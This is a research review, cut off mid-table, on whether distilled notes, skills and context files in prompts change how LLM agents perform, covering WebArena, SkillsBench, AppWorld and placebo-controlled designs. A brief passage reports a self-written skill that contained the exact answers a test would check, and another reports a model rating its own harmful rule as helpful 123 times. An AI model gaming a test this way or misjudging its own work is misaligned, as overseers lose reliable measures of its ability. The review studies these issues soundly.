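# Do distilled notes in a prompt change how language models reason, and how can the effect be tested?

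## What are distilled notes, and what would count as using them?

A distilled note is a short piece of general advice, written in plain language, that a language model reads in its prompt while it works on a task. People write some of these notes, and models write others by reviewing their own past attempts and recording what to do differently next time. Notes matter most for agents, which are language models that use tools to work on a task over several steps, because an agent ordinarily starts each task with no memory of the last one. Notes can carry lessons from one task to the next without retraining the model, and anyone can read or edit them. Most of the direct tests of whether models use the advice date from 2026 and concern agents. There is less evidence on questions that a model answers in a single response.

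Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. An agent that can search Wikipedia is asked why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. It has to identify her (Princess Victoria Melita of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha, who died in 1936) and then find the cause of her death. The names are easy to mix up. Kirill's father was Grand Duke Vladimir Alexandrovich, his son was Grand Duke Vladimir Kirillovich, and Victoria Melita's first husband was also a grand duke, Ernest Louis of Hesse.

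The agent's prompt contains two notes that a system called ExpeL distilled from earlier tasks. The first is advice to "perform a lookup for the exact name or title" when search results conflict or are ambiguous, to avoid confusing people with similar names. The second is advice to narrow the query with a role or a relationship when searches keep returning the wrong thing. A line above the notes introduces them as experience from a similar task.

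The prompt also includes the full record of an earlier success. The question was whether Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker died first, and the record lists each search, the text it returned and the final answer. A step-by-step record like this is called a trajectory. It is more concrete than a note, which gives a rule and leaves the model to work out where it applies.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues treat the agent's output as a function of these ingredients. In simplified form:

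y = model(task, full records, notes)

The task is the new question or instruction. The full records are trajectories of past attempts, usually successful ones, that the system selected as relevant. The notes are the distilled advice. The output y is everything the agent does in response, including its searches and final answer. "Model" is the language model. Its weights, the numbers set by training, are held fixed, so any effect of the notes has to come through the text of the prompt.

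This picture is more complicated for agents. The model runs again at every step, and each time its prompt also contains what the agent has seen and done so far on the present task, so the notes become a smaller and smaller part of the prompt. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), also describes each action as a sample from a probability distribution over possible actions, so the same prompt can lead to different runs.

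### Writing and serving notes

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a note into three steps, called grow, judge and serve. In the grow step, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks, and the model reads the resulting trajectories and writes short lessons. The collection of lessons is a playbook, and one complete pass through the tasks is a growth run. In the judge step, someone or something decides which lessons are worth keeping; in most systems, the model that wrote them does this. In the serve step, some or all of the lessons go into the prompt for later tasks. Those tasks produce new trajectories, and the loop can begin again, with only the text changing.

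Five systems recur in the research, and they differ in what they write and how they serve it.

- Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reflexion*, has the model write a reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt. The agent reads the last few reflections, usually one to three, when it tries the same task again.
- ExpeL carries lessons from one task to another. As Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *ExpeL*, a model compares failed and successful attempts, then adds, edits, upvotes or downvotes entries in a list of insights; the whole list goes into the prompt along with successful trajectories from similar tasks.
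- Dynamic Cheatsheet, from Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, keeps a running memory of strategies and code snippets that the model revises as it goes through a series of questions, without ever seeing the correct answers. The current memory accompanies each new question.
- ReasoningBank stores items with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, have a model judge for itself whether each attempt succeeded, draw lessons from successes and failures alike, and place the items most relevant to a new task in the agent's system instruction.
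- ACE, short for the title of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Agentic Context Engineering*, splits the work among a Generator that attempts tasks, a Reflector that extracts lessons and a Curator that turns them into itemised entries. Each entry carries counts of how often it was helpful or harmful, and ordinary software adds new entries to the growing playbook.

ACE generally adds to its memory instead of rewriting it because of a failure Zhang and colleagues observed. A model that had to rewrite its entire memory at every step cut it from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122 in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no accumulated memory.

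These systems also distil to different degrees. Luo and colleagues distinguish storage, reflection and experience. Storage keeps trajectories more or less as they are, reflection turns an attempt into a critique or correction, and experience compresses many similar attempts into general rules much shorter than the original records. Reflexion's notes count as reflection. The two notes in the Kirill example are closer to experience, since they name no person, page or search term.

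Skills do a similar job to distilled notes. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material attached. Anthropic developed a format called Agent Skills and then released it as an open standard. According to its documentation, an agent at first loads only each skill's name and description, and reads the full instructions when a task matches. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for such files, requires a skill to apply to a class of problems, and excludes system prompts, worked examples on their own and retrieved facts. A skill is therefore usually longer and more procedural than a distilled note, and it may contain code that the agent can run.

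A context file covers one code repository. The most common format, AGENTS.md, is described on its website as a README for agents, and the sample file there lists setup commands and style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected tasks from 12 repositories with such files and found that the files averaged 641 words. Developers write these files themselves or have a coding agent generate them from the repository. Much of the content describes a project and its tools, so it need not reflect any past attempt at a task. Results on skills and context files are still relevant to notes, since in each case a model receives written guidance and may or may not act on it, but they cannot be assumed to hold for notes.

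### Four claims about notes

The statement that notes "work" can mean at least four things:

1. The score claim: agents succeed more often when the notes are in the prompt.
2. The content claim: what is written in the notes causes the rise.
3. The behaviour claim: the notes change how the agent goes about the task.
4. The reasoning claim: the model works out how the advice bears on the case in front of it, and acts on that.

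The score and content claims have a simple mathematical form. Pham and colleagues write V(S) for the average success score when the agent has a set of lessons S in its prompt, and V(∅) for the average with no lessons. The score claim is that V(S) is greater than V(∅). For the content claim, let S′ be a placebo note, text with about the same length and layout as S but without the advice. The total gain then splits in two:

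V(S) − V(∅) = [V(S) − V(S′)] + [V(S′) − V(∅)]

The first bracket is the content effect, and the second is the presence effect, which is the change that comes from having any note-like text in the prompt. A gain of six points could come entirely from the content effect, entirely from the presence effect, or from a content effect of ten points combined with a presence effect of minus four.

The Kirill question shows how one claim can be true while another is false. Suppose that without notes the agent gives up after one failed search, and that with notes it tries again and finds the answer. The score claim would then be true. But the altered notes that Zhao, Wang and colleagues prepared for this example include two bland remarks, one about genres of literature and the other about art and emotion. If the agent also tried again with those in its prompt, the advice about exact names would not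 be the reason. Perhaps any text under a heading about past experience makes the agent more persistent.

Even if the real notes beat the placebo, the agent might still open the same pages in the same order as before. If the grader accepts only an exact match with a reference answer, the phrase "exact name or title" in the notes could lead the agent to answer in two words instead of a full sentence. That would raise the score without improving the search. A score can't change unless something in the output does, so the claim that notes change behaviour is informative only if it refers to the agent's method: what it looks up, what it checks and when it stops.

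An agent's method can change without the agent reasoning about the advice. It might look up the exact name on every question, even when the first result left no doubt. This habit helps on the Kirill question but wastes steps on others, where it is a mild case of over-application, which means following a note in a situation it was not meant for. An agent that reasons with the note would notice that a search has returned Kirill's son, recognise this as the kind of confusion the note describes, and look up the full name for that reason. Both agents perform the same lookup on the Kirill question. A remark such as "following the first note" in the written reasoning would not show which kind of agent wrote it, because models can write explanations that did not influence the choice.

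Nor does each claim require the ones before it. Notes can change behaviour without changing the score. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents followed the instructions in context files well, so they tested and explored more, which raised costs by over 20% on average. Success rates did not change significantly. Developer-written files raised them by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

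Notes can also make behaviour worse. Pham and colleagues examined a playbook for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps by writing code. Some of its rules required the agent always to submit a concrete answer when it finished a task, but many AppWorld tasks expect no answer. Qwen3.8-27B gave one anyway on 69.0% of those tasks with such rules in the prompt, and on 37.5% without them. The same model, acting as ACE's Reflector, had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

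### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot decide

Comparing an agent's scores with and without notes tests only the score claim, and a single comparison does not test even that reliably. Pham and colleagues grew three playbooks with the same model on the same AppWorld tasks, varying only the task order and the randomness in the model's sampling. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with these playbooks, and 78.4 without one. A researcher who had grown only one playbook could have reported a small gain or a large drop. Even the small gain is doubtful, because 4.1 points is within the 5.0 points by which a playbook's score could change when the team evaluated it again. Yet according to *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), earlier work on web agents relied, with very few exceptions, on a single self-improving run.

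Repeating the comparison deals with chance, but not with the other material that is usually added along with notes. ExpeL raised success on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, from 28% to 39%, but its agent had received past trajectories as well as insights. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues supplied them separately, insights alone gave 36% and trajectories alone 31%. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates through text, the order reversed, with 50% for insights and 55% for trajectories. Even the insights-only figures don't separate the effect of the insights' content from the effect of having any notes in the prompt.

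The instructions around the notes can matter as well. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The model solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. When they kept the system's prompt but replaced the memory with "(empty cheatsheet)", it solved 19%. So about nine of the 89 points gained came from the instructions rather than the memory. The remaining 80 are hard to attribute to advice in the ordinary sense, because early in the sequence the model found a Python program that tries every combination, stored it, and reused more or less the same code from then on. The effect on both score and behaviour was enormous, but it is little evidence of whether models can reason with a general lesson.

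Reading the trajectories only partly helps to test the behaviour claim. Zhao, Huang and colleagues noticed that an ExpeL agent looking for a pan went straight to the stove burners, while the agent without ExpeL had favoured drawers, countertops and cabinets. They attributed the difference to an insight about considering an item's typical usage. They may be right, but the agent also had records of similar successful tasks in its prompt, and one of those could have led it to the stove.

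A stronger approach is to change the notes and hold the rest of the prompt constant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this. They call an agent faithful to its experience to the extent that its behaviour changes when the experience does, and they found agents much less faithful to notes than to full records. Even a perfectly faithful agent might not be reasoning, though, because an agent that blindly obeys every note will also behave differently when the notes change.

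## Do agents with notes do better than agents without them?

Most studies of notes test whether agents succeed more often with them. Guidance that people have written or selected for the task usually raises scores, often by more than ten percentage points. For notes that agents write for themselves, the first studies reported clear gains, but later results range from large gains to losses.

### Early gains on WebArena

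One of the best-known early gains comes from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks on sites that include a shop, a forum, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab. Agent Workflow Memory uses a model to summarise successful attempts as workflows of two to five steps, and adds every workflow to the prompt for later tasks. According to figures collected in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, the workflows raised the success rate of an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 36.3%.

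Ouyang and colleagues reported larger gains for ReasoningBank on 684 of the tasks. They left out the map tasks because of problems with the website. Success rose from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also took fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average fell from 8.8 to 7.4.

Agent Workflow Memory did much worse in the same experiments. It gained 3.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lost 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even in the early results, the benefit depended on the kind of note and the model.

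### Repeating the runs

In August 2026 Ye, Li and colleagues tested both systems again with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a better harness (the software that runs the model, gives it tools and manages its context). They completed three runs in each setting, and the agent built up a new set of notes in each run. They also told the model that wrote the notes whether each attempt had actually succeeded. Ouyang and colleagues had left that judgement to a model, which can be wrong, so this change should have favoured the notes.

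The agent without notes passed 54.8% of the WebArena tasks. On a subset of 684 tasks it passed 55.3%, more than the 53.9% that Ouyang and colleagues had reached with ReasoningBank. Adding ReasoningBank raised its score on the full set to 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Three more runs gave a gain of 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the score by 0.7 points.

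Results were similar on two other benchmarks. On VisualWebArena, where the agent also has to interpret images, ReasoningBank gained 0.7 points and Agent Workflow Memory lost 0.4. On SCUBA, a set of tasks in customer-management software, ReasoningBank gained 1.4 points and Agent Workflow Memory lost 1.7. Synapse, which gives the agent past trajectories instead of distilled advice, did better on SCUBA than either of them, scoring 33.2%, compared with 29.7% for the agent without memory.

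Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods help less when the agent is already strong. That is plausible, but some of the gain in the original ReasoningBank experiments could also have been luck. When they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in those experiments, it scored 49.0% without notes, not far above the original 46.7%, yet ReasoningBank added 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the original. The comparison is loose because the harness and the set of tasks were different.

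The small average also combines large gains on some types of task with large losses on others. With GPT-5-mini, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on shopping tasks and 5.4 on GitLab tasks, but lost 4.6 on map tasks and 6.2 on tasks that span several sites.

Notes also made the results less predictable. Ye and colleagues compared the spread of scores across runs with and without notes, for two systems and 12 groups of tasks. The standard deviation was larger with notes in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and in 11 of them it grew by more than half. On GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An agent with notes can draw advice from one lucky or unlucky attempt and apply it to many later tasks, whereas without notes that attempt affects only one result. Pham and colleagues' three AppWorld playbooks had also differed widely by the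 end.

The evidence that notes increase the spread between runs is weaker for the other two models. The spread grew in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. But results differed widely between runs for all three models, with or without notes, so a gain of a few points in one run is little evidence that notes help.

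### The order of the tasks

Researchers usually give the agent WebArena's tasks in order of ID number, which tends to put the easy ones first. In two of the sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without notes passed about 75% of the early tasks but under 40% of those numbered above 150. An agent that writes notes therefore writes its first ones about tasks it can mostly do.

To test whether task order mattered, Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two ways. Order does not affect an agent that remembers nothing, so the score without notes is the baseline for every order. The table gives average pass rates for GPT-5-mini, in per cent.

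| Benchmark and system | No notes | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

Shuffling the WebArena tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of 4.5. With other models, the first shuffle left it 3.6 points below the baseline for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 below for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a serious problem for practical use, because users don't give an agent their requests in order from easy to hard. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled.

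Ye and colleagues then read a sample of the notes and found plausible advice that the agent could not follow. Many notes recommended using an API, a way for programs to request data from a site directly, but the agent could only operate a browser. Nobody had told the note-writing model about this restriction. Other notes advised getting confirmation from the user, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

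Ambiguous tasks led to irrelevant notes. One task read, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The benchmark's designers meant for the agent to find a mouth guard in the online shop. The agent gave medical advice without opening the shop, failed, and wrote a note about asking for a patient's symptoms and dental history before offering guidance. In another case, the agent correctly reported spending $0.00 on a given date, but the grading program rejected the answer because the reference answer was "0". The agent then wrote a note about checking whether purchases had been made from a different account.

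An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a success. In one map task, the agent had to determine whether Duquesne University is within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport. The site's route planner failed to load, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and used the haversine formula to calculate a straight-line distance of about 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, correctly answered yes, and saved the method as a note. The earlier a note like this entered the collection, the more often the agent retrieved and used it on later map tasks. Whether such a note appeared at all was partly chance, which may help explain why the runs differed so much.

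Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such notes by showing the note-writing model the grading criteria and any website error messages, and by telling it to avoid advice about APIs, outside websites and user confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both scores were still below the 54.8% scored by the agent without notes. Inapplicable advice seems to explain some of the loss, but the cause of the rest is unknown. Part of this fix would be hard to use outside a benchmark, because ordinary tasks rarely come with written grading criteria.

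A more flexible system for writing notes did not improve the overall score. In a further experiment, an agent reviewed each attempt and wrote files of advice, which it could reorganise and edit over several steps. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks such as managing calendars and email, the overall score fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

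### Skills that people have written or selected

The results are much better when people prepare the guidance. The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks, each paired with one or more curated skills, which people wrote or selected and then reviewed. SkillsBench ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. A test script decided whether each run passed. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

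In one task, the agent must identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The skill names Log-Pearson Type III, the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency, and gives the function calls to fit it. With this skill, agents passed 68.5% of the time. A capable programmer without training in hydrology might need the same help.

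The SkillsBench team chose tasks and skills in a way that makes gains like this more likely. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, and the team picked skills from the top quarter of its quality ratings. SkillsBench therefore measures how much a good skill helps on a task that calls for one, and the average gain over everyday tasks could be far lower. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, found no significant gain from developer-written context files.

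Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also argue that some of the skills fit their tasks too closely. They describe a task of finding days with floods, for which three skills supply the API to call, the address of the threshold data and code for detecting floods, which together come close to a step-by-step solution. SkillsBench forbids skills that contain the solution to a particular task and checks for them, but a skill allowed under this rule can still be closer to instructions for one task than to general advice.

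Even curated skills lowered average scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, although never by more than 7.4 points. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran the SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. Skills raised the overall pass rate in all nine model-harness combinations, by 4.60 to 19.54 points, but on 32 of the 87 tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

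An exam-scheduling task shows how this can happen. The task allows several methods, and the skills favour integer programming, an exact but computationally demanding way to find the best solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in the Codex harness, passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time on all three with them. One of its successful runs used a simpler search method. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same skills in the same harness. In one of those attempts, its solver also stopped early, and the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed.

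The gains that Cheng and colleagues report may come partly from an instruction in the prompt. In the runs with skills, the prompt included an instruction to consult and use them, and the runs without skills had no corresponding instruction. A reminder to follow a procedure might have made the agent more careful, whatever the procedure was.

### Skills that the model writes for itself

SkillsBench also tests whether a model can replace the curated skills with its own. In the first session, the model can read the task and inspect its files, but it doesn't have the curated skills. It gets a general guide to writing skills and an instruction to write at least one without solving the task directly. In a separate session, a fresh agent attempts the task with only the new skills available. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

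| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, and self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. In 10 of 12 selected trajectories from the Codex and Gemini agents, SkillsBench found that the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. Unread advice cannot have misled the agent, so part of the loss must come from something else in the procedure. A few runs are also missing from the self-written condition. If the scoring counts them as failures, they explain about three points of Gemini's loss and one point for each of the others.

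In Claude Code, both sessions ran in the same environment within a single trial, and writing the skill could use up the time meant for the task. On one task, the first session produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill, but saved it only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second session produced anything.

Some agents did read their skills and did worse as a result. In one task, which required calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the self-written skill listed the coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task includes a warning against assuming millimetres. However, the team later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, so the instructions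 must have been open to misreading.

The clearest success for a self-written skill was no better as evidence of learning. The model had written the skill in the test environment, and the skill contained the answers to that one task: the exact faulty components and the labels that the test would check.

The result is also limited evidence about distilled notes, because the model wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task and so had no successes or failures to learn from. The experiment mainly tests whether a model can improve its performance by writing down what it already knows or can see in the task files.

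The result has also changed between versions of SkillsBench. In the February 2026 version, self-written skills had little effect on average (−1.3 points across five combinations of model and harness). Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. In that experiment, the model wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task itself instead of handing them to a separate agent. Both the models and the experimental setup changed between versions, so the larger loss in the later version does not show that newer models write worse advice.

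### Better results with checked skills

Other experiments with machine-written skills have found substantial gains. In *Learning by Doing* (November 2026), software compiled skills from trajectories that had passed verification. With these skills, GPT-6 Luna's scenario pass rate on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, rose from 50.3% to 72.8% at low reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort had little room for improvement, but its rate still rose from 87.1% to 98.0%.

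The same study used EnterpriseOps-Gym, where file-based notes had lowered scores in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Skills helped all three models, and by more than raising reasoning effort to the maximum did. GPT-6 Luna scored 37.9% at its lowest effort with skills, compared with 33.3% at its highest effort without them. The two experiments used different models and different ways of writing advice, so the contrast doesn't prove that verification caused the different results. The study also included a separate teacher model, so its gains are not clear evidence that an agent benefits from its own lessons.

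The July 2026 survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* gives more direct evidence that checking new skills helps. One system in the survey, CoEvoSkills, uses a verifier to test new skills before storing them. Its pass rate on SkillsBench was 71.1% with the verifier and 41.1% without it. Another, SkillWeaver, has the agent practise and verify each new skill. When its developers removed these steps, the agent did worse on the hardest web tasks than an agent with no skills.

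*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) describes a system that distils material made by people into skills that a model can use. Models scored 56.8% on average with the skills and 45.0% without them, and the skills helped in all 28 combinations of model and subject area. The software wrote the skills, but much of the knowledge came from people. Classifying notes only as human-written or machine-written therefore leaves out important differences, such as where the knowledge came from and whether anyone tested it.

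### When the agent has to find the right skill

In the main SkillsBench comparison, a person has already matched the skills to the task, but an agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever skills are available. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects performance by making the choice harder in stages, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of about 34,000 published skills. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's pass rates in per cent.

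| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
| Curated skills, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 |
| A search of the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1 |
| A search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4 |
| No skills | 35.4 |

The benefit shrank from 20.0 points to 3.0, partly because the agent often didn't load useful skills. When it could choose among the curated skills, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when distracting skills were present. But loading more skills was not enough by itself. Kimi K2.5 loaded skills far more often than Claude, yet scored about the same whether it chose which skills to load (38.9%) or was told to load them all (38.5%).

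In the hardest setting, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower with skills than without them (19.8% versus 21.8%), as did Qwen3.5 (19.7% versus 20.5%). Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills distract weaker models more easily. The drops amount to only a few runs, so this conclusion is tentative.

An agent can recover some of the lost benefit by adapting the skills it finds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that comes with no curated skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of tasks without skills and 65.5% when it searched for skills and rewrote them for each task. Rewriting also gives the agent more time to explore the task, which could account for part of the improvement.

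Published skills also gave mixed results in the October study. For 23 tasks, Cheng and colleagues compared the curated skill with the most relevant alternatives from two public collections. The table shows pass rates in per cent for the top-ranked alternative.

| Agent | No skill | Curated skill | Top-ranked published skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.23 | 49.28 | 42.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 28.99 | 44.93 | 40.58 |
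| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.39 | 18.84 | 14.49 |

Published skills helped the first two agents, though less than curated skills did, and they made the weakest agent perform worse. A skill on the right topic can still leave most of the work to the agent. For a task about making laboratory measurements consistent, the top-ranked skill could convert medical units only if the agent already knew which units the data used, and working that out was a large part of the task.

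Cheng and colleagues then ranked the same skills by how many of the required operations each one supported. The new top-ranked skills raised pass rates by 4.35 points for two of the agents and 5.80 for the third. Those gains amount to three or four more passes in 69 runs, and the team developed the method on the same tasks, so it needs a test on new ones. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills picked by a simpler method, keyword search, never raised the agent's score above its score without skills. A skill matched by hand made a decisive difference only when the model lacked knowledge that the task required.

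*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that would separate several of these factors. It compares no skill, a curated skill and automatic selection from an installed library, each with the agent's memory of earlier successes switched off and on. All 11 models run in all four harnesses, so a difference between models cannot be mistaken for a difference between harnesses. The November 2026 version has no results yet. It has only four tasks so far, all in materials science and biology, which will limit how far the first results generalise.

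The evidence that notes raise scores is therefore strongest when a person has matched good guidance to the task. Results are less consistent for notes that an agent writes and keeps without checks. The comparisons don't show why scores change in either case. SkillsBench acknowledges that some of its gain could come from the extra context, and its experiment had no placebo to rule this out.

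## Is it the content of the notes that helps, or only their presence?

To find out whether the content of a note matters, researchers compare a model's score with the real note to its scores with a placebo note and with no note. The presence effect is the score with the placebo minus the score with no note, and the content effect is the score with the real note minus the score with the placebo. This split depends on the choice of placebo, because the content effect includes the effect of everything the real note has and the placebo lacks. If the placebo is much shorter than the real note, for example, the effect of length counts as content. Any useful advice in the placebo has the opposite result, because its benefit counts as presence.

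### Seven controls

The table shows what seven controls might look like for the question about Grand Duke Kirill's wife, where the real notes advise the agent to look up exact names and narrow its searches.

| Control | What the agent would read | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | The task alone | The whole note | The task and the system's usual instructions |
| Empty heading | The line introducing past experience, with nothing below it | The advice and its length | The suggestion that experience exists |
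| Meaningless filler | Two items made of random words | All meaning | Length and layout |
| Irrelevant advice of equal length | Two tips on ordering office supplies | Anything about the task | Length, layout and an instructive tone |
| Headings without the procedure | "Exact names" and "Narrower searches", with no text below | The instructions | The topic, the key terms and their order |
| Notes from another task | Two lessons on finding objects in a kitchen | The fit between advice and task | Real lessons, including any generally good habits |
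| Reversed advice | A tip to accept the first result when names are similar | The correct direction of the advice | Topic, vocabulary and length |

Even a notes heading with nothing under it might have an effect. Dynamic Cheatsheet's prompt raised scores on the Game of 24 even when its memory was empty, but the prompt also contained instructions on how to solve problems.

Replacing the notes with random words removes the most meaning, but such text is unusual in a prompt and could distract the model. Irrelevant advice reads more naturally, but the model may still try to follow it.

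Headings can give away much of the content. In the SkillsBench flood task, a heading such as "Log-Pearson Type III" would tell the agent which statistical distribution to use. If headings alone work as well as the full text, the procedure below them adds nothing measurable, but the words in the headings may still help.

Giving a model notes from another task tests whether the advice has to fit the task. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared skills based on a developer's own past sessions with skills made for another, randomly chosen developer. Personalisation made no detectable difference, with agents scoring 67.64 with the developer's own skill and 67.75 with the other developer's (p = 0.84). But both skills contained coding advice, so this comparison cannot show whether the advice was useful.

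Reversed advice can hurt the model's performance if the model follows it. The gap between real and reversed notes then includes both the benefit of the good advice and the harm from the bad advice, so it overstates how much the real notes help. A condition with no notes is needed to separate the two effects.

### Generated skills for data science

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, used irrelevant advice as the placebo. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing structured reports, and nobody edited them. Nine model configurations each attempted 56 tasks three times, passing a task if at least two of the three answers were correct. They gave each answer in a single response without tools, so the results concern single answers rather than agents.

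The placebo was a skill about setting up office supplies. It had the same kind of layout as the real skill and matched its length to within 1%. The average pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the full skill and 66.9% with the placebo.

| Effect | Calculation | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 66.9 − 68.3 | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 |
| Content | 67.5 − 66.9 | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.4 |
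| Total | 67.5 − 68.3 | −0.8 | −3.8 to +2.0 |

The intervals give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. All three include zero, so Huang found no reliable evidence that the skills helped or hurt, or that their content made a difference on average. Their content could still help by two or three points.

The content of a skill can affect a model's output even when the average effect is near zero. Each condition has 504 results, from nine configurations on 56 tasks, so the content effect of 0.6 points is a net gain of three passes. Compared with the placebo, the real skills turned 26 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures. Some of these changes must be due to chance or to the change of prompt, since the placebo also changed 35 results compared with no skill. But in at least one case the output clearly followed the skill. The task said to fill in missing ages with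 the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value, and the model did that instead.

Huang suggests that conflicts like this explain why skills did worst on data cleaning, where the pass rate fell from 57.1% to 50.8%. The placebo makes this explanation less convincing, because advice about office supplies also lowered the rate, to 52.4%. By the same subtraction, the presence of notes accounts for 4.7 of the 6.3 points lost and their content for only 1.6. These differences are six and two results out of 126, too few to settle the question.

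The experiment also had limited room to show a benefit. Without a skill, the models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and another 11 less than 30% of the time. The other 17 tasks fell in between, where better advice has the best chance of changing the result. On those 17, the pass rate was 2.6 points lower with the full skill, with an interval from −11.1 to +5.2.

Huang also did not include a skill already known to work, such as one written and tested by an expert. If such a skill had raised scores on these tasks, it would have shown that the experiment could detect a benefit from good advice, and the failure of the generated skills would be much more informative.

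### The same loss from different causes

How much of the effect comes from the notes' presence and how much from their content can differ between models. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 published web-development skills on 50 programming projects, each with 20 tasks in a fixed order. They judged which skills suited which projects, which gave 117 skill-project pairs. For each pair, the placebo was another skill from the collection that did not suit the project and was within 5% of the real skill's size.

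The real skills lowered average scores for all four models. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the share of tasks the agent passed within two attempts.

| Model | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
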